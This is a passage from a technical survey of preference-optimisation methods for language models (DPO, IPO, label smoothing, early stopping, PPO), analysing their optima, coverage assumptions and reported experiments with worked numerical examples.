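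On Anthropic's helpfulness data, this distilled version beat the fine-tuned starting model in 65.6 per cent of comparisons, and DPO beat it in 64.2 per cent. When compared with each other, each won 48.2 per cent. The distilled version did significantly better on summarisation data that the experimenters had skewed by length, both when shorter summaries won at least half of the pairs and when longer ones won more than 60 per cent. So an explicit reward model helped when the data had a misleading pattern, but made almost no difference on ordinary data. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues did not test this, as their experiments compare DPO only with their own alternative.

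### Identity preference optimisation

That alternative is identity preference optimisation (IPO). It replaces the Bradley–Terry reward with a bounded quantity, the response's average win rate against responses from a fixed distribution μ. The objective is this average win rate minus β times the KL divergence from π_ref. (Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues write τ for β.) Its maximiser is

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp( win rate of y against μ / β ).

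A win rate cannot exceed 1, so even perfect agreement among labellers changes the odds between two responses by a factor of at most e^(1/β).

Like DPO, IPO has a supervised loss on pairs. Each comparison enters it twice, once in the order (y_w, y_l) with a target gap of 1/β, and once in reverse with a target of zero. Together these amount, up to a constant, to a single squared error with a target halfway between. The IPO loss is therefore the average over the dataset of

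( h − 1/(2β) )².

On a pair with one label, the IPO loss is lowest at h = 1/(2β), and reducing the probability of y′ any further raises the loss. In the two-response example, the policy trained with IPO produces y 62 per cent of the time at β = 1 and 51 per cent at β = 10. With DPO, the probability of y approaches 100 per cent in both cases.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested the DPO and IPO losses on small bandit problems, which have a handful of possible responses and no prompt. In one problem, the dataset had three comparisons: a beat b, b beat c, and a beat c. They trained for 18,000 steps and repeated every run with ten random seeds. DPO converged to always giving a, at every value of β, while IPO stayed closer to the uniform reference policy as β rose. At β = 1, the exact IPO minimiser gives a, b and c probabilities of 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23.

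A larger test had 1,000 responses that people liked equally, a uniform reference policy, and 1,000 random comparisons. The correct policy was therefore uniform. With so few comparisons, we can expect about 23 per cent of the responses to lose at least once and never win, just by chance. DPO drove the probabilities of such responses towards zero and concentrated on a few responses that had won by chance, and raising β hardly helped. With a large β, IPO stayed nearly uniform. In a version with 100 responses, both methods approached the uniform policy as the number of comparisons grew, but IPO needed far fewer.

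These tests show the divergence clearly, but they are a poor guide to which method is better. In the indifference tests the reference policy was already optimal, which favours whichever method moves less. A given β also means different things in the two objectives. For two responses and a true win rate of p, the optimal log-ratio gap is log(p/(1 − p))/β for RLHF and (p − ½)/β for IPO. Near p = ½ the first is about four times the second, so a fairer comparison would give IPO a quarter of the β:

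| True win rate | RLHF or DPO, β = 1 | IPO, β = 1 | IPO, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.88 |

The entries are the probabilities that the ideal optimum assigns to the better response when π_ref gives each response one half. No single change of β makes the IPO column match RLHF throughout, because the log-odds can grow without limit while the win rate is bounded. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) states that IPO minimises the RLHF loss with the average win rate against π_ref's own responses as its reward. IPO is therefore exactly equivalent to a KL-regularised objective, but one with a different reward from RLHF's. In the earlier three-response example, with β = 1 and each response equally likely under μ, IPO's optimum is (0.445, 0.312, 0.243), which leaves the worst response the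 most probable, while RLHF's is (0.263, 0.316, 0.421).

The IPO optimum also depends on the sampling distribution μ, even when preferences follow Bradley–Terry. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* uses the optimum's explicit formula to separate the effect of μ from that of π_ref. Changing the source of the pairs changes the optimal policy under IPO, but not under DPO if the conditions of the previous section hold.

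IPO has its own problems on finite data. If a beat b and b beat c, its minimiser sets the log-ratio gap between a and c to 1/β. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* shows that adding a third, consistent comparison, in which a beat c, shrinks that gap, here to 2/(3β). More evidence that a is better than c brings their log-ratios closer together, because the loss has the same target gap for every compared pair. Jiang and colleagues object that IPO controls only the ratio between two compared responses, so both can drift far from their reference probabilities together. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that a fixed target gap may be too small to reverse the ranking when π_ref strongly favours the wrong response. Yang and colleagues are also concerned about this kind of reference policy.

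Later evidence from language models supports the basic contrast between the two losses. In *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026) solve for the path of the gap on one pair under idealised continuous training. With DPO, the gap grows roughly as log(β²t)/β, where t is training time, so in the long run each tenfold increase in t adds about 2.3 to the implicit-reward gap. With IPO, it converges exponentially to 1/(2β). They report the same shapes in five model families. Because they fit a constant to each scale of data, the results support the shapes more than the predicted speeds.

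### Label smoothing

A simpler remedy keeps the DPO loss and treats every label as slightly doubtful. If u is the implicit-reward gap βh, and ε is a number between 0 and ½, the smoothed loss on a pair is

−(1 − ε) log σ(u) − ε log σ(−u).

This is the loss for a pair in which y won a fraction 1 − ε of the comparisons. Its minimum is at u = log((1 − ε)/ε), which is log 4 for ε = 0.2 and about 2.9 for ε = 0.05. This gap is finite, so β again determines how far the policy moves to reach it.

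Label smoothing keeps the gap finite but does not make it accurate. With one label per pair and ε = 0.2, an isolated pair gets a gap of log 4 whether its true win rate is 0.55 or 0.99. With unlimited labels, smoothing introduces an error that plain DPO would not make. At the same ε, a true win rate of 0.8 becomes an effective rate of 0.68, and the gap falls from 1.39 to 0.75. If β is small, a finite gap can still move the policy very far from the reference. At β = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the odds between the two responses shift by a factor of about 6 × 10¹².

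Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane derive the same formula for real label noise. They find that if a fraction ε of labels are flipped, DPO's gap has a finite limit, so the noise acts as regularisation. Their derivation averages over the possible flips, which is appropriate when labels are unlimited. With a tabular policy and an isolated pair that has one recorded label, there is nothing to average over, and the gap diverges towards whichever response was labelled as preferred. Noise can regularise a neural network only to the extent that the network treats similar pairs alike and cannot fit each wrong label separately.

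The evidence that smoothing improves trained models is mixed. Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane added smoothing with ε = 0.05 to SimPO, a relative of DPO that has no reference policy. On three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, it had the highest average score of the methods they compared on IFEval, a test of instruction-following. It beat smoothed DPO by 2 to 6 points, but they attribute that margin to the missing reference policy. Slides from Google DeepMind describe smoothed DPO as good at modelling preferences but not always better at generating text. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) proposes a method that in effect varies ε by pair, smoothing more where the model's reward gap is small. That suits ambiguous pairs, but it least restrains the pairs whose gaps have already grown too large.

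### Early stopping

Developers can also stop training before the gap grows too far, as Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues acknowledge. Stopping early explains why β matters in real DPO runs even when every label is unanimous. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) describes finite training in terms of a stopping tolerance. The push on a pair weakens as its gap grows, until random variation between updates outweighs it.

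Suppose training stops when the magnitude of the loss gradient with respect to h, βσ(−βh), falls to 0.01. The log-ratio gap h is then about 22 for β = 0.1, 4.6 for β = 1, and 0.7 for β = 10. A larger β does keep the policy closer to π_ref, but the stopping point depends on the optimiser's settings and not on how strongly people prefer y. For a true win rate of 0.8, the correct gaps would be 13.9, 1.4 and 0.14.

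Early stopping also applies the same stopping time to every pair. In a simplified model that ignores word order, *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* finds that the preferred response loses probability faster when the two responses are similar. Stopping early enough for those pairs leaves pairs with more distinct responses undertrained.

Im and Li give a more favourable result for short training runs, which end while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value. If the data contains enough examples of two well-separated kinds, the model ranks nearly all new pairs correctly, even when the share of flipped labels approaches one half. But they measure only whether the gap has the right sign, so a policy can rank pairs correctly with gaps far larger or smaller than the optimal ones.

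Stopping at the lowest DPO loss on held-out pairs, the obvious method, can select a suboptimal checkpoint. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) reports training curves on which higher held-out loss coincided with better win rates for the generated text. The model's responses kept improving as it got worse at predicting preferences, so stopping at the lowest loss would have given up some of the improvement.

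## A response that was never compared: policies that DPO allows and PPO excludes

If nobody has compared a response, the data do not determine how probable a tabular policy should make it, so the DPO loss can have many minimisers. Xu and colleagues use such a response to show that PPO can never return some of these minimisers, but their example requires π_ref to give that response a probability of exactly zero. If π_ref gives every response a positive probability, two-stage RLHF with an unrestricted reward model can return the same policies as DPO. Any difference between the two methods then comes from limits on the reward model or from which minimiser each method reaches in training.

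### Every PPO solution minimises the DPO loss

The theorem compares two sets of policies for a given dataset. The DPO set contains every policy that minimises the DPO loss, and the PPO set contains every policy that two-stage RLHF can return if both stages reach their optimum. Xu and colleagues prove that the PPO set is a proper subset of the DPO set.

The inclusion follows from the change of variables. The DPO loss of any policy is the reward-model loss of its implicit reward, so it cannot fall below the lowest reward-model loss. Let r̂ be a reward that minimises the reward-model loss, and let π̂ be the policy that maximises J with r̂. The implicit reward of π̂ differs from r̂ only by β log Z(x), which cancels within each pair, so π̂ minimises the DPO loss.

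Xu and colleagues use this result to warn that removing the reward model does not remove the risk of reward exploitation. If a fitted reward overrates a bad response and PPO exploits the error, the resulting policy is also a solution of DPO.

### The counterexample

To show that the inclusion is strict, Xu and colleagues use three possible responses and no prompt. The reference policy gives y₁ and y₂ a probability of one half each, and y₃ zero. The dataset contains one comparison, in which y₁ beat y₂. If a policy gives y₁ probability a and y₂ probability b, the equal reference probabilities cancel and the DPO loss is

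log(1 + (b/a)^β).

The loss reaches its minimum of zero whenever b is 0 and a is positive. The split of the remaining probability between y₁ and y₃ makes no difference, so (0.1, 0, 0.9) minimises the loss just as well as (1, 0, 0).

PPO returns (1, 0, 0), because no finite reward can raise y₃ above its reference probability of zero, and the unanimous label reduces the probability of y₂ to zero. The policy (0.1, 0, 0.9) scores minus infinity on J, because the KL divergence is infinite for any policy that produces a response π_ref never gives.

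Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, restate the example as a family of policies, (α, 0, 1 − α). Every policy with 0 < α ≤ 1 minimises the DPO loss, and α = 1 gives the PPO solution. They attribute the difference between DPO and PPO to a constraint that DPO drops. DPO's derivation starts from policies that are optimal for some reward, but DPO then minimises the loss over all policies, including those that are not optimal for any reward.

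### Noisy labels and full support

The example breaks two conditions of the ideal case, because the label is unanimous and π_ref lacks full support. Song and colleagues object to the unanimous label. They point out that deterministic preferences require an unbounded reward, and that the example lets DPO make arbitrarily large errors in the reward it learns.

Noisy labels do not rescue the equivalence, however. Suppose y₁ wins 80 per cent of its comparisons with y₂, and β is 1. The DPO loss is then lowest for every policy that makes y₁ four times as likely as y₂:

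(0.8s, 0.2s, 1 − s), for any s above 0 and up to 1.

The fitted reward gap is now finite, at log 4, and PPO returns (0.8, 0.2, 0) whatever finite reward y₃ receives. The policy (0.08, 0.02, 0.9) has the same DPO loss, but its J value is still minus infinity. Song and colleagues reach the same conclusion with bounded rewards and only small errors on the responses π_ref can produce.

Restoring full support removes the difference, though this argument is not in Xu and colleagues' paper. Suppose π_ref gives every response a positive probability, and let π be any minimiser of the DPO loss that also does. Its implicit reward, r_π, is then finite for every response, including those that nobody compared. The reward-model loss of r_π equals the DPO loss of π, which is the lowest possible, so no reward fits the data better. Multiplying each reference probability by exp(r_π/β) gives back π, so π is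 the policy that maximises J with this reward. Two-stage RLHF with an unrestricted reward model can therefore return π.

So with full support, the two sets contain the same full-support policies. A tabular policy that gives an uncompared response exactly zero probability can also minimise the DPO loss, but RLHF would need an infinitely negative reward to match it. Language models never give a response exactly zero probability, so this exception does not apply to them. The constraint that Zeng and colleagues describe excludes nothing in this setting, because every full-support policy is optimal for its own implicit reward. Xu and colleagues' theorem is therefore consistent with the one by Swamy and colleagues, in which the solutions coincide.

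### Three responses and one compared pair

Having the same set of solutions does not mean having a good one. In the earlier example, A, B and C have reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, β is 1, and B beats A two times in three. Suppose people compare only A and B, often enough to measure that win rate exactly. The DPO loss then requires B to be 1.2 times as likely as A and puts no condition on C. Its minimisers are

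(0.5t, 0.6t, 1 − 1.1t), for any t above 0 and up to about 0.91.

RLHF has the same freedom in its first stage. The reward-model loss requires B's reward to exceed A's by log 2, but C never enters the loss, so its reward can be any number. If A has a reward of 0 and C a reward of c, maximising J gives the policy with

t = 1 / (1.1 + 0.2e^c).

As c rises from very low to very high values, t falls from 0.91 towards 0. Each full-support minimiser of the DPO loss therefore matches exactly one value of c. These figures come from the formula for the optimal policy, not from an experiment:

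| Fitted reward of C | A | B | C | J under the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.450 | 0.541 | 0.009 | 0.14 |
| 0 | 0.385 | 0.462 | 0.154 | 0.48 |
| log 4 (the true value) | 0.263 | 0.316 | 0.421 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.016 | 0.019 | 0.964 | −0.06 |

All four policies have a DPO loss of 0.637 and predict the win rate between A and B perfectly. The reference policy scores 0.49 on J, so three of the four are worse than no training, though the second is only slightly worse.

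Jiang and colleagues make the same objection to DPO as to IPO, and conclude that the KL regularisation fails when the data contain too few constraints. In the example, this criticism applies equally to two-stage RLHF. The reward model fixes c before the KL penalty is applied, so the penalty has no influence on whether c is right.

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) gives the general version in a lemma. Given any minimiser, one can get another by scaling the probabilities of all compared responses by a common factor and distributing the remaining probability among the uncompared ones in any way. If the comparisons form separate groups, each group can have its own factor.

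### How much reward a rare response needs

Full support makes the two sets match only if the reward model can give a response any finite reward. The formula for the optimal policy shows how large that reward may have to be. None of these papers carries out the calculation, but it takes one line. Let ε be the reference probability of an uncompared response, and let S be the sum of π_ref · exp(r/β) over all the other responses. For RLHF to give the uncompared response a probability of m, its reward must be

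β · [ log(1/ε) + log(m/(1 − m)) + log S ].

The required reward grows with β log(1/ε), so it rises as the response becomes rarer under π_ref. Take the noisy version of Xu and colleagues' example, with rewards of log 4 and 0 for y₁ and y₂, but let π_ref give y₃ a small positive probability and split the rest equally. The reward that would give y₃ a probability of 90 per cent is:

| Reference probability of y₃ | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
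|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 7.7 | 2.0 |
| 1 in 10⁶ | 16.9 | 2.9 |
| 1 in 10⁵⁰ | 118 | 13 |

A fifty-token reply whose tokens have an average probability of one tenth has about the probability in the last row, so that row is not extreme for language.

Now suppose the reward model's scores always lie between −5 and 5. Maximising J can then multiply a response's reference probability by at most e^(10/β), which is about 22,000 at β = 1. A response with a reference probability of one in a million can therefore reach at most 2.2 per cent, but a DPO minimiser can still give it 90 per cent. The PPO set is again strictly smaller than the DPO set, this time with full support.

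Song and colleagues argue that this difference is realistic because developers routinely clip or normalise the scores that PPO receives, whereas DPO's implicit reward has no natural bound. Song and colleagues also accept that RLHF would fail on their counterexample in the same way as DPO if a learned reward for an unseen response could grow without limit.

The protection that a bounded reward gives depends heavily on β. At β = 0.1, the same bound permits a factor of e¹⁰⁰, which excludes almost nothing. The reward model needs to score the one-in-a-million response only about 1.5 higher than y₁ for 90 per cent of the probability to move to it.

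The bound is also weaker for groups of responses than for single ones. If all the responses in a group have the same reward, the formula applies with ε as the reference probability of the whole group. A particular apologetic reply may be extremely rare even though apologetic replies make up a tenth of the reference model's output. A bounded reward model can stop the policy from concentrating on one strange string, but it protects much less against a shift towards a common style that the comparisons left out.

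### What selects one solution in practice

Two-stage RLHF removes the ambiguity in its first stage, when the reward model gives C a score. J then has a single maximiser, and PPO moves the policy towards it. If the policy starts to produce C more often than the maximiser does, C appears among the sampled responses with a larger log-ratio penalty, and later updates make it less likely. The score may still be badly wrong, since it depends entirely on how the reward model generalises.

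The DPO loss makes no such correction, because it is equally low for every minimiser. Kim and colleagues describe the uncompared region as a flat plateau. If updates from other training pairs change C's probability, nothing in the loss for this prompt reverses the change. The final policy therefore depends on where training starts, when it stops, and how the model's parameters link one response to another.

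For a tabular softmax policy, which has one adjustable number (a logit) for each response, we can calculate the result exactly. Gradient descent on the comparisons of A and B raises B's logit, lowers A's by the same amount and leaves C's unchanged. Starting from π_ref, it ends at about (0.362, 0.434, 0.205), where J is 0.54. C stays close to its reference probability of 0.2, whereas the optimal policy gives it 0.42.

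If the reward model in two-stage RLHF is tabular and starts with every reward at zero, gradient descent gives A a reward of −½ log 2, B a reward of +½ log 2 and C a reward of 0. Maximising J with those rewards produces the same policy that DPO found. So the two methods can agree even when the data don't determine C's reward, provided that the reward model and the policy start from corresponding points and have the same structure.

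Kim and colleagues prove a related result about a single gradient step. The step makes a response more probable if its actual win rate is higher than the policy implies, makes it less probable if the win rate is lower, and leaves its probability unchanged if nobody has compared it. Their result leaves out the requirement that probabilities sum to one, and in the example this requirement moves C from 0.2 to 0.205.

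This kind of training would not reach Xu and colleagues' policy (0.1, 0, 0.9), even though that policy has almost the lowest possible loss. Suppose π_ref gives y₃ a probability of one in a million and divides the rest equally between y₁ and y₂. If the labels unanimously favour y₁, tabular gradient descent raises the probability of y₁ towards 1 and makes y₃ even rarer.

A neural network shares parameters between responses, so training on A and B also changes C, which can help. Suppose that A, B and C contain zero, one and two worked examples, and that the model can change their relative probabilities only through that number. In the comparison of A and B, one extra example adds log 2 to the reward, so C receives a reward of 2 log 2, or log 4, which is its true reward. DPO then finds the optimal policy without any comparison involving C. A reward model with the same structure would lead PPO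 to the same policy. If the reward model had that structure but the policy did not, PPO would give C a probability of 0.42, and tabular DPO would give it 0.205.

Song and colleagues tested both situations with synthetic data. The first test used 100 responses described by 16 features, but the 10,000 comparisons covered only 50 of the responses. The best response was among the other 50. Both DPO and an online reinforcement-learning method made the best response more probable, while the preferred responses in the data became less probable on average. A fall in the probability of preferred responses can therefore indicate correct generalisation if better responses exist outside the dataset.

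The second test used 500 responses with no shared features, and the comparisons covered half of them. DPO raised the average probability of the uncompared half, although nothing in the data supported this. Not every tabular policy would behave this way. If a policy has one logit per response and starts from a uniform distribution, plain gradient descent spreads the compared logits apart while keeping their sum constant, which can only lower the probability of the uncompared responses. The rise must come from another feature of the set-up, perhaps the optimiser, the starting policy or the way the policy turns its parameters into probabilities. The outcome therefore seems to depend even more on details unrelated to people's preferences.

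Kim and colleagues observed the effect of shared parameters in a language model. After one gradient step on a single pair, the preferred response became more probable, the rejected one became less probable, and most other responses hardly changed. A response similar in meaning to the preferred one also became more probable, although nobody had compared it. After one step on a batch of pairs, many of the preferred responses had become less probable. They attribute this partly to similarities in meaning between responses, which allow the update for one to change the probability of another.

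Song and colleagues also tested how much the sampled KL penalty contributes. Their method, HyPO, keeps the DPO loss and adds a KL penalty on fresh responses from the policy, without a reward model or new labels. On Reddit summaries with a model of 1.4 billion parameters, HyPO's divergence from π_ref was 27.1, compared with 44.9 for DPO. GPT-4 preferred HyPO's summaries 46 per cent of the time and DPO's 42 per cent, though that gap is not much larger than the variation between runs. HyPO still had a lower win rate than PPO, so the sampled penalty seems to account for only part of PPO's advantage.

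### Minimisers that make the preferred response rare

When labels are unanimous, a policy can minimise the DPO loss without making the preferred responses likely. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* characterises the minimisers when π_ref has full support and no response appears in more than one pair. These minimisers are the limits in which the total probability of the rejected responses goes to zero and every preferred response keeps some positive probability, however small. Almost all the probability can therefore go to responses that never appear in the dataset.

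RLHF with an unregularised reward model can produce the same policies. In the example with A, B and C, suppose the data consist of one label preferring B to A. Rewards of −20 for A, 0 for B and 5 for C fit that label almost perfectly, with a loss of about 2 × 10⁻⁹. At β = 1, maximising J with these rewards gives B a probability of 1 per cent and C 99 per cent. A penalty on large rewards would prevent this by keeping C's reward near zero.

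In the paper's simplified model, which ignores word order, shared parameters can lead training towards such a policy. The model draws every word independently from the same distribution, and DPO moves probability from the preferred response to strings that repeat whichever word most distinguishes that response from the rejected one.

For example, suppose the vocabulary is "the", "cat", "dog" and "sat", every three-word string starts with a probability of 1.6 per cent, and people prefer "the cat sat" to "the dog sat". The gap can widen only if "cat" becomes more likely and "dog" less likely in every position. At β = 1, the probability of "the cat sat" first rises to about 2.2 per cent. By the time the loss has fallen to 0.0025, that probability has dropped to 0.2 per cent, and "cat cat cat" has a probability of 75 per cent.

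A reward model that scored a text by adding up a value for each word would make the same mistake. It would give "cat cat cat" the highest reward, and PPO would move towards that text even with the KL penalty. The error comes from poor generalisation, which can affect either method.

*Rethinking DPO* (2025) reports a shift of this kind in trained models. If the combined probability of the two compared responses falls on average, the lost probability must go to other responses, and the paper reports that it does in its experiments. But two long responses usually start with a negligible share of the total probability, so their decline transfers almost none to other responses. The harm or benefit depends on which uncompared responses gain probability at the expense of other uncompared responses.

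### Experiments by Xu and colleagues

Xu and colleagues tested their theorem on a synthetic problem with eight prompts and eight responses, using small neural networks for both the policy and the reward model. Each prompt had one optimal response, and the randomly generated dataset covered only some of the pairs. DPO made several uncompared responses more likely than they were under the reference policy, in one case raising the probability from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also scored some uncompared responses too highly, but PPO gave them low probabilities and learned the optimal policy.

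They credit the explicit KL penalty for PPO's success. The penalty may have helped during training, but it cannot explain the difference between exact solutions. The response whose probability rose to 0.23 had a positive reference probability, so the zero-probability counterexample does not apply to it. With full support, DPO's policy maximises J, including the KL penalty, for its own implicit reward. The test therefore compares how two networks generalised from one small dataset and how training used the result.

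Xu and colleagues ran their language-model experiments on SafeRLHF, a dataset that labels helpfulness and safety separately. They preferred the more helpful response when both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. Both DPO and PPO started from a Llama 2 7B model fine-tuned on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. They then tried three changes to DPO: first fine-tuning the model on safe responses from SafeRLHF, then removing pairs whose responses had the same safety label, and separately running DPO in repeated rounds on newly generated responses.

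| Training | Helpfulness (higher is better) | Harmfulness (lower is better) | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca fine-tuning only | −2.62 | 1.50 | 41.6% |
| DPO | −4.19 | −0.97 | 55.4% |
| DPO after fine-tuning on safe responses | −1.62 | −3.50 | 71.8% |
| Also without pairs of unsafe responses | 2.46 | −4.88 | 80.8% |
| Also without pairs of safe responses | −2.86 | −6.82 | 95.8% |
| Iterative DPO, one round | −3.22 | −5.23 | 86.7% |
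| Iterative DPO, four rounds | −2.96 | −11.07 | 99.9% |
| PPO | 1.69 | −12.08 | 99.5% |
| PPO after fine-tuning on safe responses | 4.47 | −12.33 | 99.6% |

Xu and colleagues attribute DPO's poor first result to a mismatch between the responses in the dataset and those the model tends to give. Fine-tuning on safe responses reduced the mismatch and raised the safety rate by 16.4 points. But it also taught the model safe answers directly, so reducing the mismatch may account for only part of the gain. Removing pairs affects which responses the labels favour more than which responses lack a comparison. When both responses in a pair are unsafe, for example, training on that pair still teaches the model an unsafe answer.

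Iterative DPO addresses uncompared responses most directly. In each round, the current model generates new responses, a learned reward model labels them, and the latest DPO model becomes the new reference. Responses that the model has started to produce more often therefore enter the next comparison. After four rounds, iterative DPO was as safe as PPO but much less helpful. Its improvement over ordinary DPO cannot be attributed to any one change, because it used fresh responses and a reward model, as PPO does, and also updated the reference.

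The results on programming problems are harder to explain by missing comparisons alone. Xu and colleagues used DPO to train Code Llama 34B on correct and incorrect programs from CodeContest, a set of competition problems. After one pass through the data, the model solved no test problems and produced many meaningless fragments of code. The fine-tuned model it started from solved 15.2 per cent, and the model trained with PPO solved 22.4 per cent, when each could submit ten programs chosen from 1,000 samples. A shift towards responses that nobody had compared would fit DPO's failure, but iterative DPO, which compared the model's own programs using test results, still solved only 3.2 per cent.

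These experiments date from 2024 and use models that are now old. Zeng and colleagues still rely on them in their 2026 tutorial to argue that reinforcement learning has an advantage over DPO. They cite a comparison on HH-RLHF in which GPT-4 preferred PPO's response 42 per cent of the time and DPO's 30 per cent, with 28 per cent ties. They also conclude from the three-response example that developers should not use DPO when the dataset covers the possible responses poorly. The example supports that advice for responses to which π_ref assigns zero probability. For responses a language model can produce, the case for PPO depends on whether its reward model generalises better than the policy trained by DPO, and on whether bounded scores and sampled responses keep the remaining errors small.

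## Bounded rewards and incomplete coverage: how small errors become large ones

Real training produces approximate solutions. The learned reward, whether in a separate network or implicit in DPO, is usually close to the true reward on common responses and less reliable on rare ones. These errors matter more when the trained policy gives the rare responses more often. Song and colleagues formalised this in theorems where DPO needs better coverage than RLHF. The theorems assume that the learned reward is nearly right and, for RLHF, that the second stage finds the exact optimum for that reward.

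### A counterexample with small errors

Song and colleagues rebuilt the three-response counterexample of the previous section under assumptions that favour DPO. The true reward lies between −R and R, so the preference labels are noisy. The implicit reward has a mean squared error of at most a small number ε over responses drawn from π_ref. They even require the additive constant for each prompt to be right, which comparisons alone cannot ensure. The usual argument for equivalence requires the implicit reward to be exactly right for every response, which they consider unrealistic for any supervised method.

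Even under these assumptions, J can be minus infinity. Suppose π_ref assigns probability 0.5 to each of y₁ and y₂ and 0 to y₃, the rewards of y₁ and y₂ are log 4 and 0, and β is 1. The optimal policy is (0.8, 0.2, 0). Now suppose the implicit rewards of y₁ and y₂ are both too low by 0.1, so that ε is 0.01. Their probabilities are then about 0.905 times the optimal values, or 0.724 and 0.181, and the remaining 0.095 goes to y₃. Since π_ref never produces y₃, the reverse KL is infinite. Even if ε is 0.0001, y₃ still receives about 1 per cent and J is still minus infinity. Song and colleagues prove a similar result for IPO, even at the minimum of its population loss.

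Language models never give a response exactly zero probability, so a second example in the same paper is more relevant to them. In that example, π_ref gives one response a probability of 1/n⁴, and the implicit reward is too high by n on that response and correct on all others. The mean squared error is n² times 1/n⁴, or 1/n², so it shrinks as n grows. Song and colleagues use the example to show that the forward KL, from π_ref to the policy, can be arbitrarily large.

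In the same example, let n be 20 and β be 1, and suppose that every response has a true reward of 0, so that π_ref is optimal, with J = 0. The mean squared error under π_ref is only 0.0025, because the rare response has a reference probability of 1 in 160,000. But overrating that response by 20 multiplies its odds by e²⁰, about 485 million. The trained policy then gives it 99.97 per cent of the time, and J falls to about −12.

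### Global coverage for DPO, local coverage for RLHF

Coverage puts a limit on this change of weight. Song and colleagues take π_ref as the source of the data and define global coverage as follows: no policy makes any response more than C_glo times as likely as π_ref does. If the condition holds, then

J(π*) − J(π_DPO) = O(C_glo · √ε),

which means that the loss of performance is at most a fixed multiple of C_glo · √ε.

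The proof has two steps. The first uses the fact that the trained policy maximises J for its own learned reward, so it can fall short under the true reward only if the learned reward is too low on responses from π* or too high on responses from the trained policy. The shortfall is therefore at most the difference between the average reward errors on those two sets of responses. The second step replaces both sets with samples from π_ref, where the error is known to be small. This can increase the mean squared error by up to a factor of C_glo for each of the two responses, or C_glo² in all, so the root mean squared error grows by at most a factor of C_glo.

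A policy could give any single response a probability of 1, so C_glo is 1 divided by the smallest reference probability. It is infinite if π_ref gives some response zero probability, as in the first example. For a language model it is finite but enormous. If a fifty-token reply has a reference probability of 1 in 10⁵⁰, ε would have to be below about 10⁻¹⁰⁰ for the bound to be informative.

For RLHF, Song and colleagues assume that the reward model's scores lie between −R′ and R′. The KL divergence of the RLHF policy from π_ref is then at most 2R′/β. To see why, compare the two policies on J with the fitted reward. The RLHF policy must score at least as well as π_ref, which pays no penalty. So its penalty, β times the divergence, cannot exceed the reward it gains, which is at most 2R′. Coverage then matters only for policies within that distance of π_ref. If none of them makes a response more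 than C_KL times as likely as π_ref does, the bound becomes

J(π*) − J(π_RLHF) = O(C_KL · √ε).

C_KL is never larger than C_glo, but it may not be much smaller. With scores between −5 and 5 and β = 1, the divergence can be as large as 10. A policy that gives the fifty-token reply 8 per cent of the time, and otherwise follows π_ref, has a divergence of about 9, so C_KL is at least 8 × 10⁴⁸. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a small divergence allows exponentially large probability ratios, and they also assume that C_KL is reasonably small.

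The previous section's cap on probability ratios is tighter in this case. If the true reward has the same bound, the cap also applies to π*, so it can replace C_KL in the proof. Its value is about 22,000 at β = 1 but e¹⁰⁰ at β = 0.1.

The example with n = 20 shows both cases. A reward model with scores between −5 and 5 can rate the rare response at most 10 points above the others. At β = 1, the exact RLHF policy then gives that response 12 per cent of the time and scores −1.1, compared with −12 for the DPO policy. At β = 0.1, both policies almost always give it, and both score −1.2.

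### Why a reward model has a bound and a log-ratio does not

Both theorems assume the same average accuracy, but only the RLHF theorem also assumes that the scores are bounded. Song and colleagues justify this by noting that scores are commonly clipped, which is easy because a reward model outputs one number per response.

The implicit reward is β times the log-ratio for the whole response, which is the sum of the log-ratios for its tokens. If each token in a 50-token response becomes twice as likely as it was under π_ref, the log-ratio is about 35. For 500 tokens, it is about 347. The only upper limit on the implicit reward is β log(1/π_ref), because a probability cannot exceed 1. This limit is highest for the responses that are rarest under π_ref, where a tight limit would be most useful, and there is no lower limit.

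Clipping a reward score limits how much probability an uncompared response can gain. Clipping the log-ratio inside the DPO loss would not, because it would only remove the incentive to widen the gap between two compared responses beyond a certain point.

### Whether DPO would return such a policy

Gopalan and colleagues object that it is unclear whether DPO could ever output the implicit reward that Song and colleagues constructed. The objection is fair, because the theorem shows only that a policy with a small average error exists, and DPO might never find it. Gopalan and colleagues' own example, in which the policy has too few parameters, does not need a gap in coverage.

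The DPO loss alone does not rule out the policy in the three-response example. The policy's implicit rewards for y₁ and y₂ are too low by the same amount, so their difference is exactly right. If people compare only those two responses, the policy minimises the population loss and is one of the minimisers described in the previous section.

Training would exclude this policy, though, because a softmax policy that starts as an exact copy of π_ref gives y₃ zero probability, and gradient steps cannot raise a probability of zero. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) and *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) exclude it by definition, assigning the worst possible DPO loss to any policy that produces a response π_ref never gives.

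With full support, neither argument applies. In the example with n = 20, a thousand pairs sampled from π_ref have only about a 1 per cent chance of including the rare response, so the data will usually contain no evidence about it. With unlimited labels, the response would eventually appear and DPO would correct its implicit reward. Until then, whether DPO overrates the response depends on how the network generalises from other responses. The theorem allows for a very bad outcome but does not establish how likely it is.

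### HyPO: a KL penalty on fresh samples

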